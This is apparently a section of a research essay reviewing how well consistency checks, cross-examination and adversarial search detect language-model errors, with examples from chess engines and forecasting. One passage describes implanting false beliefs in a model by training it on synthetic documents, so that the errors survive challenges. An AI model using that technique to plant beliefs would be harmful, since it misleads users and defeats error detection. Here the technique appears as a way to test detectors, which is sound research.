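Tan and colleagues also tested how well existing methods detect the two kinds of error. They used a score called AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. One of the methods, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

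The low scores mostly follow from the definition. The researchers had selected these errors because 15 samples agreed, so a method that looks for disagreement between samples had almost nothing to find. Scores can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little and look more suspicious than the wrong ones. Methods without repeated sampling also struggled, which the definition doesn't guarantee. When the researchers asked each model whether its own answer was true, the scores were between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent ones.

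A poor result can also come from the way a method measures agreement. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) compared several methods on models that reason at length before answering. Semantic entropy scored only 0.52 to 0.56 on five such models, versus 0.70 to 0.77 on an ordinary model. Another method converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were. It scored 0.73 to 0.76 on the same five models. The samples evidently still contained useful disagreement that semantic entropy did not detect.

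### Why the type of question matters

The same model can make consistent mistakes in one subject and random ones in another. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompts for several sets of multiple-choice questions, for instance by shuffling the options. The models, most of them several years old, got only 25 to 30% of answers right on both TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, and Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. But their errors were mostly consistent on TruthfulQA and mostly random on Med-HALT.

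The published figures for one of the models, GPT-NeoX-20B, put limits on the detection rate of a test that counts any change of answer between prompts as a failure. On TruthfulQA, the model was wrong on about 80% of the questions and changed its answer on only 23%. Even if every change involved a wrong answer, the test would catch at most 23/80, or 29%, of the errors. On Med-HALT, the model was right on 29% of the questions and changed its answer on 52%. Even if it changed every right answer, it must also have changed wrong answers on another 23% of the questions, so the test would catch at least 23/71, or about a third, of the errors. A tester who measured the detection rate on Med-HALT's medical questions would therefore overestimate how well the test works on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

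Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common error-detection methods detect consistency rather than correctness. These models gave answers that were both right and stable on only 15 to 20% of the questions, so perhaps a third of their right answers depended on the wording of the prompt.

The results for open-ended numerical answers conflict. As with Lewis's witnesses, agreement should be stronger evidence when there are more possible answers, so it should count for more on AIME than on GPQA. Ding found a higher rank correlation between agreement and correctness on AIME for every model and prompt. The correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly, was between 0.20 and 0.38 on GPQA and between 0.31 and 0.59 on AIME. But on FinQA, which also requires a number, 83% of the wrong answers passed.

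The number of possible answers matters only if a model's mistakes are spread over them. In a hard competition problem, a model that makes a mistake can arrive at almost any answer. In FinQA, a model may misread which table row the question refers to and then calculate the same wrong number every time. The looser scoring of free-form answers may also explain part of the difference. Either way, a tester cannot assume that agreement on a number is strong evidence just because many other numbers were possible.

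### Errors that two models share

A second model can catch an error that the first one always repeats, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Of the 4,264 items that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered, Zhang and colleagues found 159 on which both were coherent and wrong. They calculated that the models would share about 44.9 errors if they erred independently, and so reported 3.5 times the expected number. But the 44.9 appears to cover shared errors of every kind, not just coherent ones. If so, it should be compared with all 282 shared errors, which is more than six times the expected number.

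If the two models made about the same number of errors, these figures imply that each was wrong on about 64% of the items the other got wrong. If their errors had been independent, that share would have been about 10%.

Such an excess doesn't prove that the models share misconceptions, because hard questions raise every model's error rate. Suppose two models are always right on half the questions and wrong on 20% of the other half, independently of each other. Each is wrong 10% of the time, so a tester who ignored the difference in difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 1% of the questions, but the actual figure would be 2%. Even when both models are wrong, their answers can differ, and comparing them would still reveal a problem.

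Ding counted how often models chose the same wrong option. Out of 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15, and they gave the same wrong answer on 10 of those. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, and the same as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. If the models had picked wrong options independently, with the same general preference for certain letters, they would have matched on only 27 to 38% of the questions both got wrong. The Opus result could be due to chance, but the other two probably are not.

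Tan and colleagues report much less overlap. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This measure is different because it includes all of the first model's self-consistent errors, even on questions the second model answered correctly. The closest equivalent in Ding's data is the share of all GPT-4.1's errors that the Claude models repeated. GPT-4.1 was wrong on roughly 24 of the 46 questions, and the Claude models repeated between 6 and 10 of those answers (25 to 42%).

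That is still well above 9.6%, for several possible reasons. Llama 3.1-70B is five times the size of the Qwen model and probably knows more of the answers. Tan and colleagues used open questions, which allow more wrong answers than four-option questions do. They also required the second model to repeat the error in every sample. And some of the shared answers on GPQA may be right and the key wrong. All four of Ding's models chose D on one question for which the key gives B.

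Even with this much overlap, a second model can be a better check than more samples from the first. Repetition caught about 29% of GPT-4.1's errors on GPQA, while comparing its answers with a Claude model's would have caught roughly 58 to 75% of them on these 46 questions. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 questions, and 6 to 10 of those shared answers were wrong, so 55 to 79% were right, compared with about 48% of GPT-4.1's answers overall. The sample is small, and a tester who used the more accurate Claude models would have started with more right answers.

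Tan and colleagues used a second model in another way, giving it the first model's answer and training a small classifier to recognise errors from the second model's internal activity. Combining this classifier with one for the first model's own activity raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. This method requires access to both models' internal activity and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, so it is no longer a test that works without an answer key.

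### Testing the surrounding facts

A coherence test can also ask about related facts instead of repeating or rewording the question. If a model has invented an answer, it may not have invented everything that would have to be true along with it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, developed a score based on this idea. For each of 2,000 questions, they prepared about eight questions on neighbouring facts. If the answer is a certain mathematician, for example, the neighbouring questions might concern that person's nationality and career. The score multiplies the share of samples in which the model answers the main question correctly by an average of its success on the neighbouring ones:

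score = p(main answer right) × [p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ]^(1/m)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the shares of correct answers to the m neighbouring questions. Because the average is geometric, one very poor result lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

The researchers started with 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They showed the model a fabricated discussion in which several other AI systems gave the same wrong answer, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Perfect agreement between samples therefore did not predict whether the model would keep its answer when other systems disagreed.

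Scores on the neighbouring facts did partly predict how much accuracy would fall. In a milder version of the experiment with four models, the researchers compared the 35% of questions with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. Misleading remarks from simulated peers reduced accuracy by 11 to 19 percentage points in the high-scoring group and by 23 to 29 points in the low-scoring group. The low-scoring questions also tended to be about harder and more obscure facts, which may explain some of the difference.

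This is evidence that the score predicts whether a model will keep a right answer under pressure. It doesn't show whether neighbouring facts separate right answers from wrong ones better than repetition does, because the models had initially answered every question in the comparison correctly. There are therefore no wrong answers from which to calculate a detection rate. The score also depends on an answer key for the neighbouring questions, whereas a coherence test would check only whether the answers fit together.

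If anything, the study shows how a coherence test could raise false alarms. One question asked for the city in Waldo County, Maine, where a certain railway line began. The model answered Belfast in every sample, but when the researchers asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. Because these answers contradict each other, the model would have failed the test, even though its answer about the railway was right.

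*Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) comes closer to comparing context with repetition. Its method samples what the model would write next after giving an answer and uses these continuations to judge whether the answer is right. On one dataset, with the total number of samples fixed at 16, this detected errors better than 16 repetitions of the answer. Extra repetitions improved detection for Llama 3.1 but made little difference for Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Continuations differ from questions about neighbouring facts because the model produces them with its earlier answer in view and may elaborate on the mistake. To measure how often questions about neighbouring facts catch errors, a tester would have to collect wrong answers that the model gives consistently, ask about the surrounding facts in separate chats, and count how many of the wrong answers the replies contradict.

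## Searching for contradictions instead of sampling at random

In most experiments so far, testers prepared their questions in advance or drew them at random, without looking for places where a particular model was likely to contradict itself. An adversarial search looks for those places, either by using each result to choose the next question or by using knowledge of how the model works. If it finds contradictions that random questions miss, it has a higher detection rate, so when it finds none, that is stronger evidence that the model's answers are coherent.

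### Turning the chessboard

The clearest comparison of the two methods is a 2023 test of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero by Fluri and colleagues. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling needs the king and rook on particular squares, but no other chess rule depends on the board's orientation. Even a beginner can therefore verify that rotating or reflecting a position with no pawns and no castling rights cannot change who is winning.

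Such positions are rare in master games, so the researchers generated their own, giving White and Black the same four pieces each. Leela evaluates a position by exploring possible continuations, and the number of "nodes" sets how deeply it searches. With Leela set to 1,600 nodes, the researchers compared 50,000 random positions with 50,000 from a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution.

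The algorithm starts with 1,000 random boards. It scores each one by the gap between Leela's evaluations before and after rotating the board 180 degrees, and favours the boards with the largest gaps as parents of the next generation. It swaps pieces between pairs of parents and makes small random changes, such as moving one piece to an empty square. After at most 20 generations, it starts again with new random boards.

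| Gap between the two evaluations | Random positions | Genetic algorithm (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5 to 8.9% |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7 to 3.8% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9 to 1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2 to 0.5% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08 to 0.2% |
| Above 1 | None | None in two runs, under 0.01% in the third |

A gap of 0.5 is half the difference between a draw and a win. The genetic algorithm found gaps this large 4 to 10 times as often as random sampling did, but it found fewer small gaps. One possible reason is that the algorithm used only the half-turn. In the main experiment, the researchers applied seven symmetries to each random position and recorded the largest gap. If they did the same here, the random positions had more chances to show a small gap, and the advantage of searching is larger than the table shows. In any case, the search helped only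 with the large gaps it was looking for, and a tester who wanted to find gaps of just over 0.05 would have done better with random positions.

### What a clean run is worth

The next calculation is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose a tester examines 1,000 positions from a new engine and finds no gap above 0.5. The engine may have no such faults, in which case a clean run is certain. Or it may have them as often as Leela did. If v is the share of positions with such a gap, and the positions are independent, a faulty engine produces a clean run with probability (1 − v)¹⁰⁰⁰. The likelihood ratio in favour of the faultless engine is therefore:

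1 / (1 − v)¹⁰⁰⁰

For random positions, v is 0.05%. A faulty engine would have a 61% chance of a clean run, so a clean run multiplies the odds that the engine has no such faults by only about 1.6. For searched positions, v is 0.3% if we use the middle of the three runs. The chance of a clean run then falls to 5%, and the factor rises to about 20. If the tester began with a 50% belief that the engine had no such faults, a clean random run would raise it to 62% and a clean searched run to 95%. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 6,000 random positions to match the searched run.

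The factor of 20 depends heavily on its assumptions. It would be about 7 at the lowest of the three searched rates and about 150 at the highest. Positions from a genetic algorithm are also not independent, because many descend from the same parents. If the faults came in groups of 30 related positions, an average of 3 per 1,000 would mean that only one batch of 1,000 in ten contained any. A faulty engine would then pass 90% of the time, and the factor would be only 1.1.

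One way round this is to treat the whole search as a single test. All three runs of 50,000 positions found gaps above 0.5. A tester who began by considering every detection rate equally likely would now give a fourth run on a similar engine a 4/5 chance of finding one, so a clean run would multiply the odds by 5. The multiplier is low because there were only three runs. However, random sampling of 50,000 positions also finds about 25 such gaps, so the search is most useful when the tester can test only a few positions or when faults are very rare. At 1,600 nodes, only the genetic algorithm found a gap above 1.

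A search that finds no contradictions also doesn't give an upper bound on how often they occur in ordinary use. The rule of three requires a random sample, and a genetic algorithm deliberately produces an unrepresentative one. Random sampling is the right method for estimating how common contradictions are, and searching is better for finding out whether there are any.

### Rarer contradictions in stronger engines

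Searching for contradictions becomes more important as a system improves, because random questions then reveal fewer of them. Fluri and colleagues showed this by testing the chess engine Leela on positions from master games. Playing the engine's recommended move should leave its evaluation roughly unchanged, but the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions when Leela used a single node, 0.2% at 400 nodes and 0.03% at 3,200.

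The improvement was slow. When the engine searched 3,200 nodes instead of 400, the number of gaps fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on their size. If the trend continued, making gaps above 0.05 ten times rarer would take nearly 80 times as many nodes. As gaps become rarer, finding none in a random sample also becomes weaker evidence that there are none. A sample of 1,000 random positions with no gaps above 0.25 is about 7 times as likely if the engine has no such gaps as it is if they occur at the 400-node rate. Compared with the 3,200-node rate, it is only about 1.35 times as likely.

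A chess player objected in an online discussion that Leela was not superhuman at these settings. He said its evaluations become precise only with much more searching, and that a few hundred nodes might leave it somewhere between a strong amateur and a grandmaster. When he tested one of the published contradictions on his own copy, it found the same clearly winning move in both versions of the position after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds.

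The researchers replied that a 2021 version of Leela had an estimated rating of about 3,000 with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000. The best human players are rated a little above 2,800. The researchers had also found similar contradictions in Stockfish, another leading engine. The objector then agreed that Leela was almost certainly superhuman with hundreds of nodes, though probably not with one.

The contradictions would be errors at any playing strength, but the dispute matters because the method is meant for systems whose answers no human can check, and contradictions in a weaker engine would provide less evidence about such systems. The example with 12,000 nodes also shows that a contradiction can disappear when the engine searches longer, so a tester should use the settings that people will rely on.

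### Aiming at the decisive fact

A tester who can see inside a model may not need trial and error to find contradictions. In a second experiment, Fluri and colleagues used an older language model that reads the facts of a legal case and predicts whether a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. They had GPT-3.5 reword one fact in each of 500 cases and checked that the meaning had not changed.

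Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the model's verdict, and only if its original prediction was already close to 50%. The researchers then reworded the fact to which the model's final attention layer gave the most weight. Attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Rewording that fact reversed 50% of the model's predictions of no violation, but only 7% of its predictions of a violation.

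The 50% is a contradiction rate, not a detection rate, because it counts right and wrong predictions together. Targeting the decisive fact could also raise the false-alarm rate, because a slight change of meaning is most likely to alter a correct verdict when it affects the fact the verdict depends on. The manual checks therefore matter more here than for a random fact.

The researchers' other legal experiment used the rule that a worse criminal record should never help a defendant. They gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects and made ten changes to each record, such as adding earlier crimes or turning a misdemeanour into a felony. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail for one record but granted it for a worse one. They suggest that contradictions were less common than in their forecasting tests because each suspect was described by only a few features, which made a simple rule easy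 to apply. Even an exhaustive search would find no contradictions if the model followed a bad simple rule, such as refusing bail to everybody.

### Evidence about the model and about one answer

These experiments searched over many inputs, so their results are more useful for judging the model as a whole than for judging whether Leela is right about one particular position. If 0.05% of random positions have large gaps, the next random position still has a 99.95% chance of not having one. Finding no contradictions doesn't show that Leela is right either, since it may misjudge a position equally badly before and after a rotation.

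To learn about one answer, the tester has to keep it fixed and aim every question at it. The detection rate is then the chance that these questions expose the answer if it is wrong. The result is weak evidence about the model's other answers, because a model may answer fifty questions about the capital of Australia consistently and still give the wrong date for the country's federation.

### Cross-examination

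Lawyers test a witness's statement by asking questions that might draw out a contradiction. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models that are now old. One model, the examinee, makes a factual claim. An examiner model asks the examinee questions about the claim, decides from the replies whether to ask more, and then judges the claim correct or incorrect. The examiner can be the same model as the examinee, with different instructions.

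In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asked who the god of marriage was, who Zeus's wife was and whether Hera was connected with marriage. The examinee named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and described Hera as the goddess of marriage, so the examiner rejected the claim. An examination took six or seven questions on average.

Cohen and colleagues report how many wrong claims the examiner rejected and what share of its rejections were justified. These figures and the examinee's accuracy give approximate values for d and f. The table covers GPT-3 as both examiner and examinee, using the majority verdict of three examinations.

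| Question set | Right before the test | d | f | Right after a pass | Right after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 80% | 0.78 | 0.05 | 94% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 74% | 0.72 | 0.05 | 91% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 0.77 | 0.20 | 78% | 21% |
| PopQA | 44% | 0.71 | 0.20 | 69% | 18% |

Passing the test multiplied the odds that a claim was right by 2.8 to 4.3. For repeated sampling on GPQA, the range was 1.2 to 1.9, though the models and questions were different. In the same study, asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught only 18 to 23% of its errors.

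Some of this success may not come from contradictions, because the examiner judges the claim as a whole and can use its own knowledge as well as the examinee's replies. Cohen and colleagues counted a claim as rejected when the examiner reached no clear verdict, which happened in 9 to 15% of examinations and probably caused some of the false alarms.

The benefit of follow-up questions is also less clear than the paper suggests. It reports that the examiner caught noticeably fewer errors without them, but it compares that result with the majority verdict of three examinations. A single examination of GPT-3 caught about 68% of errors on average, with or without follow-up questions. The follow-ups did raise the share of rejections that were justified by about three percentage points. The larger gain seems to come from examining each claim three times.

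Later work helps explain why targeted questions can detect errors better than repeated sampling. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested a small Llama model on questions about scientists that required combining several facts. It found that models could often give the separate facts correctly and still answer the combined question wrongly. Semantic entropy, which relies on repeated samples, had an AUROC of only 0.52 on such questions, barely better than chance. But when a model can give the separate facts correctly, asking for them one at a time should produce replies that contradict its wrong answer.

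The choice of questions may also matter more than their number. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. An examiner that adapted its questions to the conversation exposed more invented details than fixed or yes-or-no questions did, and varied contexts mattered more than conversation length.

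Writing good questions automatically is still difficult. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a program that breaks a model's explanation into simple statements and turns them into yes-or-no questions, each with the reply that a consistent model should give. Human raters judged 45% of the best version's attempts fully sound. Another 30% produced no usable question, and 25% produced a flawed one, usually because it could not reveal a contradiction. More than a third of the questions that reached the model being tested were therefore flawed. Passing a question that cannot reveal a contradiction is no evidence of consistency, and if the expected reply is wrong, a sensible answer counts as a failure.

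A different model may find more errors in an answer than the model that wrote it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors in two reviews. When a different model did one of the two reviews, the pair found 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from using two different ones.

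### Measuring the power of a search with planted errors

A search that finds no contradiction is hard to interpret if nobody knows how often it catches wrong answers. Suppose a tester thinks the search is equally likely to catch 90% of wrong answers or 10%. The average miss rate is then 50%, so under a hard rule a pass doubles the odds that the answer is right. If the tester knew that the search caught 90%, a pass would multiply the odds by 10.

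The tester can estimate the detection rate by planting errors and counting how many the search finds. Several recent studies have done this with AI systems that review scientific papers. These systems look for mistakes in a document rather than contradictions between a model's answers, but the calibration works the same way.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the study reported all its measures.

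These results depend heavily on which errors the tester plants. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all of the errors. The results also depend on the proportion of each kind of error. Suppose the combined systems raise no false alarms and catch every error except omissions of the kind they missed. Nobody knows what share of real errors are of this kind. A pass multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 14 if the share is 7%, but by 2.5 if it is 40%.

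Severity has a similar effect. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems caught 57 to 73% of subtle errors, while the weakest missed most errors even when they were blatant. A single check's detection rate can also vary with the model being tested. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a program that uses little compute to look for local inconsistencies while a model is reasoning. It flagged 22% of one model's wrong answers and 72% of another's. Even if it never flagged a right answer, a pass would multiply the odds that an answer is right by only 1.3 for the first model, compared with 3.6 for the second.

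Cohen and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison of planted and natural errors. Besides examining the models' own mistakes, the researchers asked each model to make up a false answer to every question, then cross-examined it on that answer.

| Question set | GPT-3's own errors caught | Requested errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 78% | 76% |
| TriviaQA | 72% | 98.5% |
| Natural Questions | 77% | 92% |
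| PopQA | 71% | 88% |

On three of the four sets, the planted errors were much easier to catch than the model's own. A tester who calibrated the TriviaQA examination with planted errors would conclude that a pass multiplies the odds by about 63, but the figure for the model's own errors was 3.4. This is probably because a model that gives a wrong answer on request can often produce the right one, which then appears in its other replies. When it makes a mistake of its own, it may be unable to produce the right answer.

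Training can produce more realistic planted errors. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making a model treat a false statement as true. One was to train the model on tens of thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the statement were true. Errors planted this way mostly survived challenges, whereas models that were only told to accept a false statement often abandoned it. Exposing trained-in errors is therefore a harder test of a search than exposing instructed ones.

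Planted errors measure only the detection rate, so the tester also needs correct material to measure false alarms. Litvak did not measure false alarms, although the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. *EduPanel* (2026) measured both rates for human experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly challenged 10% of the correct ratings. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a rating is right by 1.6, and a failure multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 4.4. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes to measure detection and asked people to judge whether each issue the checker raised was real.

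### False alarms from repeated searching

Under a hard rule that the tester has applied correctly, a longer search can't turn a fully correct set of answers into a failure. With soft rules it can. If each test has a 1% chance of failing a right answer, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 tests fails is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Suppose each test also has a 3% chance of failing a wrong answer. The table shows how the value of the evidence depends on what the tester counts as a failure.

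| What counts as a failure | d | f | A failure multiplies the odds of error by | A pass multiplies the odds of correctness by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, which fails | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 | 1.02 |
| Any of 100 tests fails | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| At least three of 100 fail | 0.58 | 0.08 | 7.3 | 2.2 |

If one failed test is enough to count the whole search as a failure, the search is another example of the reversed case, in which a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. A tester who finds one contradiction in 100 attempts and reports only that contradiction makes the evidence look twice as strong as it is. Requiring at least three failed tests makes an overall failure stronger evidence again, but makes a pass weaker evidence. Testers should choose the threshold before they start searching and report how many tests they ran.

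Adversarial searches have a further problem when the questions are in ordinary language. The rewording that changes a model's answer most tends to be one that also changes the question's meaning. If 2% of rewordings change the meaning, a set of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one of them, and the search is likely to find it. Chess doesn't have this problem because a rotated board is always equivalent to the original under the rules.

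Experiments in which models check their own work show the same trade-off. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), repeated checks flagged more of the wrong solutions, but the share of right solutions that the models left alone fell sharply. Combining nine checks with stricter or looser rules did not solve this, and every version spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. Song cites an earlier, non-peer-reviewed experiment of his own in which a second round of review raised false positives by 62% without finding more of the planted errors.

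### Errors with no contradiction to find

A search can fail to find a contradiction because it uses the wrong questions or because the model's answers contain none. The result looks the same either way. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations to find out what had happened. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one question incorrectly. The researchers suggest that the model had learned many false statements that agreed with one another.

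One of their examples shows how hard it is to be sure that a model's answers are coherent. A model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners, and confirmed this under questioning, adding that three edges meet at each one. Those replies are consistent with each other, but they describe a cube. An octahedron has six vertices and eight faces. Eight vertices with three edges each make 12 edges, because every edge joins two vertices. In any convex solid with flat faces, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. If the examiner had asked one more question, about the number of faces, and the model had correctly answered eight, the total would have been 8 − 12 + 8 = 4, which contradicts this rule.

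Slocum and colleagues found far fewer contradictions in beliefs they had planted through training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to accept 24 false statements, one at a time, including that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked questions that did not mention the statement, such as ones about safety rules in commercial bakeries or the cost of maintaining ovens. Except for the most implausible statements, the model's answers mostly fitted the false belief. In a separate test, another model spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing against the belief. The trained model usually kept the belief and often defended it with details from its training documents.

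The most implausible statements were easier to expose because they conflicted with so much else the model had learned. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text that made it. A search that included both requests would have caught the error. For the oven temperature, however, the same search would probably have found many answers that were all wrong in the same direction.

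## Whether more coherent models are more accurate

Even if a pass is weak evidence about a particular answer, coherence tests might help someone choose between models. A company that needs forecasts for 2030 can't wait to find out which model is most accurate, but it can count each model's contradictions today. The count is a useful guide only if models with fewer contradictions also make fewer errors. Paleka and colleagues tested this in 2024, using forecasts whose outcomes they could look up. The models they tested are now old, but the study shows how to make the comparison and what can go wrong.

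### Measuring a contradiction by the profit it allows

The researchers tested ten kinds of rule and needed a common unit for the size of a contradiction. They chose the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, as in a Dutch book. If prices stayed fixed, the trader could turn any contradiction into unlimited profit by placing larger bets. They therefore imagined a market in which each trade moves the price. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to q earns:

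ln(q / p) if the event happens

ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it does not

The "arbitrage measure" is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The trader maximizes this profit by moving the probabilities to 0.449 and 0.551, which sum to 1.

| Trade | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Event, from 0.5 to 0.449 | −0.1065 | 0.0962 |
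| Negation, from 0.6 to 0.551 | 0.1166 | −0.0861 |
| Both | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The contradiction therefore has a size of 0.01, which is also the researchers' threshold for a failure under every rule.

The same gap produces a larger profit when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but they guarantee a profit of 0.057, more than five times as much. The first probability implies an 11% chance that the event will not happen, while the second is only 1%.

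Paleka and colleagues used a second measure, which compares each gap with random error. They imagined a forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs, then calculated how unusual the gap would be for that forecaster.

### Coherence and accuracy among forecasters

The study used eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Some of them forecast both with and without written reasoning, which made 15 forecasters. The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. A language model then combined the questions into sets linked by one of the ten rules. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets.

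The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

The table shows the correlation between the size of forecasters' contradictions, measured by arbitrage, and their Brier scores. A positive figure means that forecasters with smaller contradictions tended to be more accurate.

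| Rule for events A, B and C | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same product rule for A, B and C | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| p(A and B) is within the limits that p(A) and p(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases have equal probabilities | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, p(A) ≤ p(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
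| p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × p(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| p(A or B) is within the limits that p(A) and p(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two product rules for conditional probability were the best predictors of accuracy, while several other rules barely predicted it. One possible reason is that a forecaster who always answers 0.5 satisfies seven of the ten rules. That forecaster breaks the two product rules, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and the rule that splits "A or B" into two exclusive parts. On the news questions, these three rules had the highest correlations with accuracy. The pattern is weaker on the website questions, where the correlation for the "A or B" rule was only 0.20.

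Paleka and colleagues report that some checks correlate with accuracy at over 0.9, but only one of their 40 correlations for individual rules is that high. The correlation also depends on the measure used. For the rule that calculates p(A) from two conditional probabilities, the same forecasts on website questions give a correlation of 0.20 by the arbitrage measure and 0.77 by the random-error measure. Across all ten rules, the correlation by the random-error measure is 0.85 on website questions and 0.66 on news questions.

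These figures are uncertain because there were so few forecasters. The researchers left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, so at most 14 remained, and several were the same model with a different prompt. Even with 14 independent forecasters, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.60 would run from 0.10 to 0.86, and the interval around −0.36 would run from −0.75 to 0.21. The results therefore don't establish that negation tests work on one set of questions but not the other. The 0.92 is probably too high, because chance usually inflates the largest of 40 uncertain figures.

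General ability explains part of the relation, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, since better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. They found that Brier scores correlated with error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The arbitrage measure, taken over all ten coherence tests, correlated with the Brier scores only slightly more strongly than MMLU did.

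The researchers also published 3,000 tests on events too far off to check, using questions that resolve no later than 2028. Anyone can run these tests now, but using the results to measure accuracy requires assuming that the correlation from the summer of 2024 also holds for newer models and more distant events.

### Coherence as beliefs change

A forecaster's probabilities should also be consistent over time. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities that might later replace it, as with a tester's belief before a test. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

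He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured how far language models depart from this ideal as they reason. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, the belief expressed at each step. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the changes:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The Martingale Score, M, is zero on average for a perfect Bayesian. A positive score means the model tends to become surer of whatever it already favoured. If M is 0.04, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.02 more at the next step than a belief of 0.3 does.

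When models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On forecasting questions, combinations with M further from zero also had worse Brier scores. In the fitted relation, the Brier score was slightly better than 0.25 when M was zero and worse than 0.25 when M was 0.04. The link remained after the researchers allowed for differences in subject, model, prompt and method of reasoning. They did not demonstrate the link for decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper, and they suggest that such decisions are too noisy to measure accuracy against.

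This is some evidence that coherent updating is associated with accurate forecasting. He et al. call the relation causal, but the prompt they used to make models keep their first view could also have harmed accuracy in other ways. They also relied on GPT-4o to rate the beliefs expressed in the text, although its ratings correlated with those of two human raters at 0.72 and 0.88.

A model can score zero and still update badly. A model that raises every belief by 0.1 scores zero because the change doesn't depend on the earlier belief, even though anybody could predict the change. A model that never changes its beliefs also scores zero.

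### The consistency dilemma

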